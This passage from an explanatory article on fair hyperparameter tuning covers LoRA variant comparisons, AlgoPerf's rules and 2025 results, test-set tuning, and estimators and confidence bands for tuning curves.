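Lee and colleagues then compared LoRA with nine variants, using up to 16 learning rates for each. Their results for Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, show what a fixed learning rate can do. The scores are average accuracy on mathematics problems over three runs, and PiSSA is a variant that starts the thin matrices from the main components of the original weights:

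| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | PiSSA by 4.55 points |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | PiSSA by 3.14 points |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | LoRA by 1.35 points |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | LoRA by 4.30 points |
| Best for each | 20.46% | 20.68% | PiSSA by 0.22 points |

A paper that used only a learning rate of 0.0002 could report that PiSSA clearly wins, and one that used only 0.0011 could report that it clearly loses. When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference between them is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

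The different learning rates have a fairly simple explanation. Imagine a single weight x with the loss c·x²/2, where c measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is c·x, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

x ← x − η·c·x = (1 − ηc)·x

On a quadratic loss with curvature c, the best learning rate is 1/c, which reaches the minimum in one step, and any rate above 2/c moves x further from the minimum. If the curvature is ten times as high, the best learning rate is a tenth as large. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature and needed a learning rate ten times lower. The match is looser for other variants, two of which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a learning rate only about 18 times lower.

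When each of the ten methods used its best learning rate, their scores on Qwen3-0.6B were within 0.84 points of one another. The gaps on other models and tasks were mostly below two points, and the order of the methods changed with the adapter rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks but led by 0.33 at the highest. Lee and colleagues kept warmup and the learning-rate schedule fixed, so some variants might improve with a fuller search.

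Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also has many variants. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tests 20 versions of DPO, the most common method of this kind, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.76% with a spread of 2.27 points. Because of this noise and the strict test needed to compare so many versions, a variant would have to lead by roughly six points to count as significantly better. The result makes very large gains unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain of two or three points.

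Some LoRA variants have still beaten LoRA when it also had a good learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compares methods across a range of learning rates on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. LoRA's average rose from 55.23 at the lowest learning rate to 79.66 at its best. Several variants beat it at low learning rates, but only RaSA had a significantly higher peak, at 81.37. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, whose developers ran thorough learning-rate sweeps and still reported a lead of about 2% on Llama models. Lee and colleagues did not include RaSA or LoRA-One in the nine variants they tested, and both leads are about as large as the gaps they found between tuned methods. Running the same search for both variants on the same models would be a good test of whether they are better.

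## What counts as an equal tuning budget

Two searches can match in their hyperparameter values, their number of trials, their computing time or their search space. Making one of these equal often makes another unequal, so "equally tuned" could mean several different things in a paper.

### Same values, same compute or same search space

Using the same values for every method takes the least work and is the least fair. Even one method needs different values for different tasks. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, drew 100 configurations for each of four optimizers and trained every one on eight tasks, including image classification and translation. Write v(w, h) for the error of configuration h on task w, and v*(w) for the lowest error that any of the 100 reached on that task. They calculated

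Φ = min over h of [ max over w of |v(w, h) − v*(w)| / v*(w) ]

Each configuration has a worst shortfall across the tasks, and Φ is the smallest of these. Φ was 0.17 for NAdamW, 0.20 for AdamW, and 0.23 and 0.24 for two versions of SGD with momentum. So any single AdamW configuration reused on every task would be at least 20% worse than a tuned one on some task. Each configuration had only one run, so v*(w) includes some luck and the true shortfalls are probably a little smaller.

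Equal computing time seems fairer because people pay for time, but it also rewards whoever has the faster code. With the slow Muon implementation that Akhtar and colleagues used, the GPU time of 23 AdamW trials would be enough for only seven to ten complete Muon trials. A faster implementation would allow more without any change to the algorithm. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, found that one speech-recognition network took twice as long to train in JAX as in PyTorch, the two main deep-learning frameworks, until they added a faster routine to JAX.

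A shared search space wastes trials when the methods need different ranges. For some of their experiments, Dahl and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 for AdamW and from 0.001 to 10 for SGD with momentum. A common range from 0.00001 to 10, searched on a logarithmic scale, would put a third of each method's trials outside the range chosen for that method. Methods also can't share a range for a hyperparameter that only one of them has.

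The optimizers being compared must also be tuned for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on an image network for 186,666 steps, and again for 233,333. Both searches selected the same configuration, and the median errors over 20 seeds were 22.7% and 22.6%. The learning rate falls more slowly in the longer run, so that run takes 25% more steps to reach almost the same error. Researchers who tune a baseline for the lowest possible error have little reason to shorten their runs, so a new optimizer tuned for speed can look 20% faster than that baseline without being any better.

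### Twenty trials for two hyperparameters or six

Equal numbers of trials is probably the most natural rule, and the argument over it is about methods with different numbers of hyperparameters. Suppose method A has two and method B has six, and each gets 20 random trials. As in the earlier example, a good result requires every hyperparameter that matters to land in the right fifth of its range. Both of A's matter, so its chance of at least one good trial is 1 − (24/25)^20, or 56%. B's chance depends on how many of its six matter:

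| B's hyperparameters that matter | Chance of a good result in 20 trials | Trials B needs to match A's 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 20 |
| 3 | 15% | 102 |
| 4 | 3% | 510 |
| 6 | 0.1% | about 12,800 |

Now suppose B is the better method. When the search finds a good configuration, B's loss is 3.25 and A's is 3.27. Otherwise, both have a loss of 3.30. If four of B's hyperparameters matter, A averages 3.283 after 20 trials and B averages 3.298, so A appears better. After 2,000 trials each, B is ahead, averaging about 3.252 to A's 3.270.

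Someone who wants to know which method can reach the lower loss will call the 20-trial result biased. Allowing ten trials per hyperparameter, which gives A 20 trials and B 60, doesn't fully correct this, because B's chance is still only 9%. A full correction would require knowing how many of B's hyperparameters matter, which is usually one of the things researchers run the search to find out.

The other view is that B's low score fairly reflects the difficulty of tuning its extra settings. A user who can run only 20 trials would do better with A. B's developers could also have avoided the low score by finding good defaults for four of the six hyperparameters, leaving users with two to tune. Dahl and colleagues take roughly this position. They treat the tuning procedure, including the search space, as part of the method, and want methods that are easier to tune to have an advantage.

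The right tuning budget depends on what a paper claims. If it recommends a method to people with small budgets, it can give every method the same small number of trials. That comparison isn't enough to show that one method reaches a lower loss than another, because the ranking could change with more trials and mislead a company about to run thousands.

Whether tuning budgets are equal depends on the user the comparison is meant for. Each method should get the number of trials or the computing time that this user has, and its search space should be chosen for that budget before anyone sees the results. All methods should have the same tuning goal and the same rule for selecting a configuration. A paper can cover users with different budgets by including tuning curves, which plot performance against the number of trials.

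### Experience as hidden tuning

A method's tuning budget includes the earlier trials that produced its good defaults and narrow search ranges. AdamW has had far more of these trials than an optimizer published last month, so giving each twenty new trials may not make their budgets equal.

An experiment by Dahl and colleagues suggests how much this knowledge helps. They compared two search spaces for AdamW. The narrow one had learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decays from 0.02 to 0.5, with β₁ fixed at 0.9. The broad one had learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02 and weight decays from 0.000005 to 2, and also varied β₁. They trained 100 configurations from each and simulated searches of 20 trials by resampling the results. The narrow space did better on all eight tasks. On one image network, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one.

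The broad space contains every configuration in the narrow one, so with enough trials it can't do worse. But on a logarithmic scale, the narrow ranges cover only 39% of the broad range for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay. About 10% of draws from the broad space fall within both narrow ranges, or two trials in 20. Getting 20 such trials would take about 200 draws, so by this rough measure, knowing the right ranges cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of ten. If AdamW gets the narrow space and a new optimizer gets a broad one, AdamW has a much larger effective tuning budget even when both get the same number of trials.

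One answer to this objection is that today's users already have AdamW's search ranges, so a comparison meant to help them should include those ranges. That seems right for a practical recommendation, but the result then reflects years of experience with AdamW as well as its update rule, so it doesn't show that the update rule is better. A researcher who cares about the update rule could rerun AdamW with ranges as wide as the new optimizer's. If AdamW still does better, that earlier experience is unlikely to be the reason.

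The new method also has a hidden tuning budget. If researchers try 1,000 ideas on a few tasks and keep one that works "without much tuning", they did much of the tuning when they chose the idea. Dahl and colleagues call this "off the books" tuning. They think it is nearly impossible to measure, but harmless if the finished method works on new tasks. This suggests comparing the methods on tasks that neither set of developers has used.

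### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf is a benchmark for training algorithms from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. It is the most thorough attempt so far to put these ideas into rules. In the version that Dahl and colleagues published in 2023, the main track, called external tuning, works like this:

1. Submitters provide an algorithm and either a search space or a list of 20 configurations. They have to use the same space or list for every task, although they can set the batch size separately for each.
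2. The benchmark has eight fixed tasks, called workloads, each with a target error and a time limit. After submissions close, the organizers also draw a variant of each workload, with a different activation function for instance. An algorithm that fails on the variant gets no credit for the original.
3. On each workload, the organizers run 20 trials from the search space. They use quasirandom search, which spreads the draws more evenly than ordinary random search.
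4. They select the trial that reaches the validation target first, and record how long that trial took to reach a separate test target.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 five times, which makes 100 trials, and take the median of the five times.

The five repeats represent five people tuning the algorithm independently, and the median is the result a typical person would get. If three of the five searches fail, the algorithm fails on that workload.

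To combine the workloads, the benchmark divides each submission's time by the fastest submission's time on the same workload. If that ratio is r, the scoring rule amounts to a credit of

(4 − r) / 3

with no credit when r is above 4 or the submission misses the target. The fastest submission gets 1, and one that takes 1.75 times as long gets 0.75. The final score is the average over the eight workloads.

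A separate self-tuning track allows no outside tuning. Each repeat is a single run, and any time the algorithm spends trying out settings counts towards its result, but the time limit is three times as long. This track suits someone with one machine, while the main track suits someone who can run all 20 trials in parallel and wait only for the fastest. The main track's score therefore leaves out the computing used by the other 19 trials.

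These rules equalise the tuning that a user does on each new task, but not what developers do beforehand. Submitters may hard-code a setting that they found with a large search, because the setting still has to work on every workload. A rich laboratory can therefore prepare a better list of settings than a student can, and the eight workloads used for testing are public. The variants exist partly to discourage submitters from tuning to those eight workloads.

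### The 2025 competition

Kasimbeg and colleagues report the first competition under these rules. To save computing, the organizers cut the number of trials from 20 to five and used six variants instead of eight. Each submission to the main track still took 14 × 5 × 5 = 350 runs, compared with 1,400 for 20 trials. The average submission needed 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or about 28,000 GPU-hours. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organizers computed all the results themselves, but they were not fully independent of the contestants, since several of the competition paper's authors had also entered algorithms. To keep the contest fair, MLCommons barred some entries from winning prize money, including those from the chairs of its working group.

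A version of Distributed Shampoo, which accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together, won the main track. On average it trained 28% faster than the NAdamW baseline. It was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads, but it won because it trained most of them reliably. The two best entries both used a list of five configurations instead of a search space, so none of their trials depended on a random draw. But two other entries that used lists scored below the baseline.

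In the self-tuning track, only Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, beat the baseline. It was 8% faster than that track's baseline and, on the seven workloads that both could train, 10% faster than the main track's baseline, even though the latter used the best of five trials. Another entry ran three NAdamW configurations in sequence, with all three counted in its training time, and took 92% longer than the baseline on average. A good fixed configuration did much better than a small search whose time was counted.

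Still, outside tuning helped the best methods. Distributed Shampoo was 24% faster than the self-tuned winner on the workloads both could train, and the self-tuned winner would have come eighth in the main track.

The average speedups are less reliable than the rankings. A submission that missed a target was treated as if it had reached it just after the time limit. This overstates the speedups of unreliable methods, and one entry came third by average speedup although it earned credit on only four workloads. The organizers also dropped the separate test targets, so they used the same validation target to select the fastest of five trials and to score it. Each recorded time in the main track is therefore slightly too short. The time limits and targets also give submitters information about how long to train and what error to expect, which nobody has on a new problem.

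The self-tuning rules have since become stricter. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a version in which each submitter provides one configuration for nine workloads, and the time limit is 1.5 times the main track's, down from three times. The 2025 results supported a shorter limit, because whenever Schedule-Free AdamW reached a target, it did so within the main track's limit.

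### A smaller protocol for diffusion models

Few researchers have enough compute to run AlgoPerf's procedure for a single paper. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller procedure to compare seven optimizers on diffusion models, which learn to generate text or images by repairing corrupted examples. The four tasks were encyclopedia text, small molecules, news sentences and photographs of faces.

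Bolatov and colleagues gave every optimizer 100 trials on each of the encyclopedia and molecule tasks and 50 on each of the other two. Each trial lasted at most a fifth of a full run. TPE proposed the configurations, and Hyperband stopped weak trials early. The researchers then trained each winning configuration in three new full-length runs. The search took 2,100 trials, equivalent to at most 420 full runs, and the final comparison took 84 full runs. Together they used about 1,400 GPU-hours, a twentieth of what an average submission needed in AlgoPerf's main track, though on different GPUs.

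AdamW was a strong baseline, but it lost on two of the four tasks. On news sentences, Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 and AdamW 68.2, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. On molecules, SOAP led only narrowly, 2.066 to 2.072. Bolatov and colleagues counted a difference as real if it was more than twice its standard error over the three pairs of runs. This test is loose with so few pairs. If the differences are normally distributed, two equally good optimizers would appear to differ about 18% of the time, so confirming the small gaps on molecules would take more seeds.

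The protocol is also not fully equal. The search covered learning rate, weight decay and clipping for every optimizer, but some optimizers had extra hyperparameters to cover in the same number of trials. Ten of the selected values were still at the edge of their grids after the team had widened some of the grids. On the face task, Muon and MARS-M never got the wider grid. Warmup stayed at 10% of training for every optimizer, which Bolatov and colleagues say treats the optimizers evenly but is not the best value for any of them.

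The short trials may also have missed a failure. On news sentences, the training objective changes halfway through, at step 15,000, and Lion diverged after the change in two of its three final runs. The trials were one fifth as long, so they ended at step 6,000. If the objective was also set to change at step 15,000 in the trials, they ended too early to show the problem.

### Why the best score is partly luck

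Even a perfectly equal search gives the wrong number if the paper reports the winning validation score. Suppose that K configurations are all equally good, and that each score differs from the true value by random noise with standard deviation τ. On average, the best of them looks better than it is by

- 1.16τ for 5 trials
- 1.87τ for 20 trials
- 2.51τ for 100 trials

If K equally good configurations are scored with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation τ, the lowest loss is too low by at most τ·√(2 ln K) on average. With τ = 0.005, the actual average error is about 0.009 for the best of 20 trials and 0.013 for the best of 100. A paper that gave its new method 100 trials and an equally good baseline 20 would find an average lead of about 0.003 from luck alone. More trials usually find a better configuration as well, but they make its measured loss a less reliable estimate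 of its true loss.

Rerunning the winning configuration with new seeds removes the part of the noise that comes from the seed. The rest comes from the choice of held-out examples, and removing it requires a separate test set. Only noise that differs between configurations can change which one wins. An easy set of validation examples, for instance, doesn't affect the choice because it raises every configuration's score together.

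When it does, the result can be overtuning, which Schneider and colleagues measure as

overtuning = test error of the final choice − lowest test error of any configuration that was the leader at some point

Suppose a search finds three configurations, each with the lowest validation error so far. Their validation errors are 10.0%, 9.0% and 8.8%, and their test errors are 10.5%, 9.2% and 9.5%. The third configuration's validation error is 0.7 points below its test error, but overtuning is only 0.3 points, the increase in test error from the second configuration to the third. Dividing this by 1.3 points, the largest improvement in test error over the first configuration, gives a relative overtuning of 0.23. A value above 1 means that the final configuration has a higher test error than the first, which happened in about 10% of the searches analyzed.

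That 10% is an average over very different collections. There was almost no overtuning in Klein and Hutter's grid of small networks. In two other collections, more than half of the searches showed some overtuning, and more than 15% ended up worse than they started. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches that could have improved the test score by less than 0.001, because the ratio would be unstable for them. The measure compares the final choice only with earlier leaders, so it misses any good configuration that never led on validation data.

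### Tuning on the test set

Selecting the configuration on the test set puts all of this luck into the published number. Textbooks forbid it, but it happens, partly because some popular benchmarks keep their test labels secret, so researchers use one public set both to select a configuration and to report its result. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the harm on two image-like benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight networks on each. For every network, they made 30 fresh splits of the data and ran 30 random trials on each split, training 36,000 models in total. From each set of 30 trials, they selected one configuration by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

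Tuning on the test set always improved average results, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, about half the usual variation between runs. In 48% of cases there, both rules chose equally good configurations, nearly always the same one. On MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs, the gain was 0.99 to 1.58 points. When every network was tuned the same way, the rankings hardly changed. On two of the five benchmarks, one pair of adjacent networks swapped places, but their scores were too close to separate. The top-ranked network stayed the same on every benchmark.

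Tuning only one side on the test set can change a ranking. On MNIST-1D, a small synthetic benchmark, the best network scored 64.59% and the third-best 63.58% when both were tuned without the test set. With test-set tuning, the third-best scored 64.75%, enough to overtake the best network's original score. The study therefore supports Fregonara and colleagues' claim that consistent test-set tuning may leave a ranking intact, but it does not justify comparing a test-tuned result with a published baseline without knowing how the baseline's developers tuned it.

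Random search is also a mild way to misuse a test set, since Bayesian search or a person adjusting settings by hand can respond to earlier test scores and might exploit them more. One extra experiment with 100 trials gave similar results to those with 30, but the study doesn't cover thousands of trials, or many research groups reusing the same test set for years.

### A time limit that one program ignored

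Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found both unequal compute and test-set selection in their own work. They had compared Orcetra, their program for finding a good model and its hyperparameters, with two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 tabular datasets. The models were mostly ensembles of decision trees, but the same mistakes are possible with deep networks. With a limit of 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

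Orcetra checked its time limit only before starting a new model and never interrupted training. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best result, while the other systems selected their models on training data and used the test set once.

Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra selected on validation data, an outside process enforced a deadline, and every program got the same share of the machine. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, while FLAML won 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%. Orcetra no longer had a statistically significant lead over either.

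To separate the effect of test-set selection from that of unequal computing, Zhang and Zhao recorded validation and test scores for the same candidates on 104 datasets. Orcetra got 37.5% of the wins when candidates were selected on the test set and 32.7% when they were selected on validation data. This 4.8-point difference is much smaller than the total fall of 25 points, and Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest to unequal computing. Test-set selection raised accuracy by an average of only 0.27 points. The formula τ·√(2 ln K) had given an estimate of up to 1.30 points, using the full sampling error of a single model's accuracy as τ. But all the candidates were scored on the same test examples, so most of that error cancelled out when they were compared.

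The evidence that the fall happened is stronger than the evidence that computing caused it. In an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML had almost equal median times, 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets, so unequal time can't explain much of its advantage there. Test-set selection may have mattered more in the original runs than in the repeat, where Orcetra tried a median of only 16 candidates. Zhang and Zhao say that their method understates the original effect.

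The repeat was not perfectly equal either. Orcetra's search still took a median of 68 seconds, and AutoGluon ran without one of its usual model types throughout. Each dataset had a single split, and the shares of wins are uncertain by a few percentage points, so the new ranking of the three programs means little. The first table of results showed none of these problems. Reporting the actual running times would have revealed the largest one, and reporting how often the search read the test scores would have revealed the other.

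## Reporting performance against the number of trials

A best validation accuracy of 80% could come from five trials or from 500, so a reader who can run only two trials can't tell from that number what accuracy to expect. If a paper compares two methods by their best scores alone, the reader also can't tell whether both methods had the same number of trials.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes that papers also publish a tuning curve, which plots the expected performance of the best configuration found against the number of trials. Researchers can draw this curve from a single random search, with no extra training.

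### How the curve follows from one random search

Write V for the validation score of one random trial. The best of n trials scores at most v only if all n of them do. The trials are independent, so the chances multiply:

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)^n

If 90% of trials score 70 or less, the best of five has a 59% chance of scoring 70 or less, and the best of 20 has a 12% chance. Subtracting the chance that the best is below v leaves the chance that it is exactly v. The expected best score is then the average of the possible scores, weighted by those chances:

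expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Nobody knows the true P(V ≤ v), so Dodge, Card and colleagues estimate it as the share of trials in the search that scored v or less. That share comes from all N trials, whatever n is. After a search of 50 trials, the estimate for the best of two uses all 50 scores, not just the first two. (The formula printed in the paper has n in this place, which looks like a slip, since the text describes using all N.)

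Suppose a search of five trials gives validation scores of 60, 62, 65, 70 and 80. For one trial, each score has a chance of 1/5, so the expected best is the mean, 67.4. For two trials, the chances are:

| Score | Share of trials at or below it | Chance that the best of two is at or below it | Chance that the best of two equals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/25 |
| 62 | 2/5 | 4/25 | 3/25 |
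| 65 | 3/5 | 9/25 | 5/25 |
| 70 | 4/5 | 16/25 | 7/25 |
| 80 | 5/5 | 25/25 | 9/25 |

Weighting each score by the last column gives 1,781/25 = 71.24. Someone who runs two trials should therefore expect a score of about 71, well below the 80 that a paper would normally report.

### The argument over bias

The figure of 71.24 is slightly too low because it averages over all 25 ordered pairs of scores, including five in which the same trial appears twice. In those five, the second trial cannot improve on the first. A real search of two trials would almost never repeat both the configuration and the seed. Without the repeats, and ignoring order, there are ten pairs. The best score is 62 in one of them, 65 in two, 70 in three and 80 in four, for an average of 72.2.

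Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator is too low on average for any n above one, unless the scores don't vary. They proposed drawing without replacement, which gives an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the weight on the jth score is

original: (j^n − (j − 1)^n) / N^n

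unbiased: C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two estimates move apart as n approaches N:

| Trials (n) | Original estimator | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.40 | 67.40 |
| 2 | 71.24 | 72.20 |
| 3 | 73.59 | 75.50 |
| 4 | 75.18 | 78.00 |
| 5 | 76.30 | 80.00 |

The bias can reverse a comparison between models. Tang and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to real tuning results for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a plain feed-forward network, so that they could simulate many searches and know the true curves. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after enough trials. With searches of 25 trials, the original estimator on average wrongly put the feed-forward network ahead from the 20th trial on.

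Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, the team behind the original estimator, replied that bias is only part of the error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The unbiased estimator has more variance because it puts more weight on the top scores. At n = 5 in the example, it equals the best score, so one lucky trial determines the estimate. If that trial had scored 75 instead of 80, the unbiased estimate would fall by 5 points and the original by 3.4. In simulated searches of 30 trials, the original estimator had the lowest mean squared error. A third estimator, which also allows repeats but counts each set of trials once regardless of order, had less variance than the original but more bias.

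They also tested how often each estimator ranks the worse model higher. They ran 100 trials each for a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a simpler linear text classifier, and the CNN was ahead at every number of trials. They then repeatedly sampled smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from these results. The unbiased estimator ranked the linear classifier higher more often than the original estimator did, so they recommend the original. But they compared the two only at n = N, where the unbiased estimator has the most variance. When n is much smaller than N, the choice of estimator hardly matters.

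The original estimator can be unfair when two methods had different numbers of trials. If two equally good methods have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, the true expected best of 20 trials is 95.2 for both. The original estimator averages 94.8 for a method with 100 trials and 92.7 for one with 20. The unbiased estimator averages 95.2 for both, so it is the safer choice here.

### Comparisons that depend on the number of trials

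Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) used tuning curves to re-examine several published comparisons. The simplest compared logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, with a CNN at grading sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. Each got 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about 10 trials, and the CNN was ahead after that.

The best accuracies were 40.5% for the CNN and 39.8% for logistic regression. If a paper reported only those two numbers, the CNN would look like the better choice for everyone, including people who can run only five trials. The CNN's lead is small, at about eight of the 1,101 validation sentences. Logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the comparison counted time instead of trials. One run took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a CNN run took 39 seconds on a GPU, so 50 trials of logistic regression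 took as long as two of the CNN.

Their next comparison, which did count time, covered three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier: fixed word vectors called GloVe, and a larger pretrained model called ELMo, either frozen or fine-tuned. Earlier work had found that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it. The curves showed the same result for searches of about six hours to one day, but fine-tuning was better with ten days. With less than two hours, GloVe was best, which makes sense because a single run with frozen ELMo took nearly that long.

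Readers can also use a tuning curve to estimate how many trials it takes to match a published score. For BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, matching the published score on the SQuAD benchmark took 55 random trials, or about 18 GPU-days. The original paper hadn't reported how the model was tuned. The 18 GPU-days are an estimate of what a newcomer would need with random search. BiDAF's developers may have needed much less if they started from good guesses.

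The same method raised doubts about a published ranking. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, had ranked its own model, DGEM, above three baselines. It took about two random trials to match the published score of the simplest baseline and 20 to match DGEM's, which suggests that the baselines had received less tuning. After 100 trials each, two of the baselines reached best validation accuracies of 82.8% and 82.7%, while DGEM and the simplest baseline both reached 81.2%.

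Some trials differ only in their random seeds. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times across four tasks without changing any hyperparameters. The expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs (625 on three of the tasks). On one of them, RTE, the best run scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On another, the best BERT run beat the published scores of three newer models.

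Some of that rise is probably luck with the validation examples. RTE has only 277 of them, so seven points is about 20 examples. A paper can remove this kind of luck by still ranking the trials by validation score but averaging their test scores. If the five trials in the example had test scores of 60, 61, 66, 69 and 76, in the same order, the unbiased estimate for two trials would be 70.4 instead of 72.2.

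### Confidence bands

A tuning curve from a short search is an uncertain estimate. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the LSTM and feed-forward results that Tang and colleagues had used. In the first sample, the LSTM overtook the feed-forward network after 20 trials with the original estimator and after 13 with the unbiased one. In the second, it never did with either estimator. The choice of sample therefore mattered more than the choice of estimator, and the curves alone did not show how much they depended on the sample.

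Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and recalculates the estimate each time. It works badly here because resampling can never produce a score above the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals for the best score in 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time, even with 50 trials to resample.

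Lourie and colleagues instead build a band around the curve in three steps:

1. Use the N scores to calculate upper and lower limits on P(V ≤ v), chosen to hold for every v at once.
2. Raise both limits to the power k, which turns them into limits for the best of k trials.
3. Find the median best score under each limit. These two scores are the edges of the band at k trials.

They use the median because a very rare, very high score could shift the mean by any amount. The median is also easy to interpret, since half of all searches do better and half do worse. For k trials, it is the score v at which P(V ≤ v)^k = 1/2, where V is the score of a single trial. For ten trials, 93.3% of single trials score at or below it.

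An 80% band contains the whole true median curve in 80% of experiments. This is a stronger guarantee than covering each point 80% of the time, since a band with only pointwise coverage could miss some part of the curve in far more than 20% of experiments. The guarantee holds for any number of trials and any continuous score distribution. For scores that take only a few values, a wider version of the band contains the whole curve in at least 80% of experiments.

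They tested the bands on two language models, DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, with 48 trials each. As a rough rule, they call the evidence for a difference weak if one band excludes the other model's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap over a substantial stretch. By this rule, there was strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 was better. But two 80% bands both contain their true curves in only 64% of such experiments, so a careful comparison would use a higher confidence level.

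An 80% confidence band needs about 6.25 × k trials to bound the first k points of the curve from above. A search of 48 trials therefore bounds only the first seven or eight points, and bounding the first 50 takes about 310 trials. Beyond the bounded points, the band's upper edge is just the highest possible score. Lourie and colleagues conclude that DeBERTaV3 is better at every budget, but the evidence beyond about eight trials comes mostly from the estimated curves.

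A search can easily miss rare configurations. If one configuration in 48 is excellent, a random search of 48 trials has a 36% chance of missing every excellent one. No method can rule out such configurations from the observed scores alone.

### Estimating results beyond the last trial

Tuning curves tend to flatten towards the right, which can make a search look finished when it isn't. Neither estimator can exceed the best observed score. In the five-trial example, the original formula gives almost exactly 80 for 100 trials, even if untested configurations would score 90. Dodge, Card and colleagues therefore make no claims beyond the N trials run.

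Going further requires an assumption about the scores that the search hasn't seen. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, propose one based on the shape of the loss. Near the best configuration, they assume, the expected loss rises with the square of the distance from it, and the seed adds bell-shaped noise. To come within a gap g of the lowest loss, a configuration must then be within a distance proportional to √g in every direction that matters. If there are γ such directions, the share of configurations that qualify is

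share within g of the best ∝ g^(γ/2)

The best of n random trials is typically about a one-in-n configuration. Setting the share to 1/n gives

remaining gap after n trials ∝ n^(−2/γ)

leaving aside the noise. Ten times as many trials make the gap 100 times smaller if γ is 1, ten times smaller if γ is 2, but only about three times smaller if γ is 4. Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters, and estimate it from the scores of a random search. Adkins and colleagues' effective dimension captures a similar idea but requires retuning subsets of the hyperparameters.

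The assumption held up well in experiments on a small language model, a fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 and an image network, with 1,024 random trials each. The best 34 to 57% of scores followed the predicted distribution closely. When eight of the image network's configurations were retrained 128 times each, the noise was bell-shaped and about equally large for all but the two worst.

They then simulated having only 48 trials of each model. Bands that made no assumption about the shape of the loss stopped being useful after eight trials, while the new bands extended past 48. The new bands contained the true curves whenever the older ones did. Still, the user has to judge by eye where the predicted shape begins, and an unrepresentative sample misleads both methods. If the search missed a better region, the fitted curve will level off at the wrong score.

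How well the scores fit the predicted distribution can also help show whether a search was thorough. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two placements of a language model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. When the layers came before each main component, the scores readily matched the predicted distribution. When they came after, only the very best scores did, a sign that this version was harder to tune.

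The same study found that larger models were easier to tune. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. By the formula for random search, finding such a configuration with 95% probability takes 37 trials on the smallest model and ten on the 134-million-weight model. A tuning curve from a small model may therefore overstate how many trials a larger one needs. This may not hold in every setting, since weight decay mattered most in the largest of Jeha and colleagues' models.

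The difficulty of tuning small models can also hide real patterns. When Lourie and colleagues tried to predict how loss falls with model size, 4 or 16 configurations per size were too few to show a reliable trend. The trend was clear but imprecise with 64 configurations and accurate with 256.

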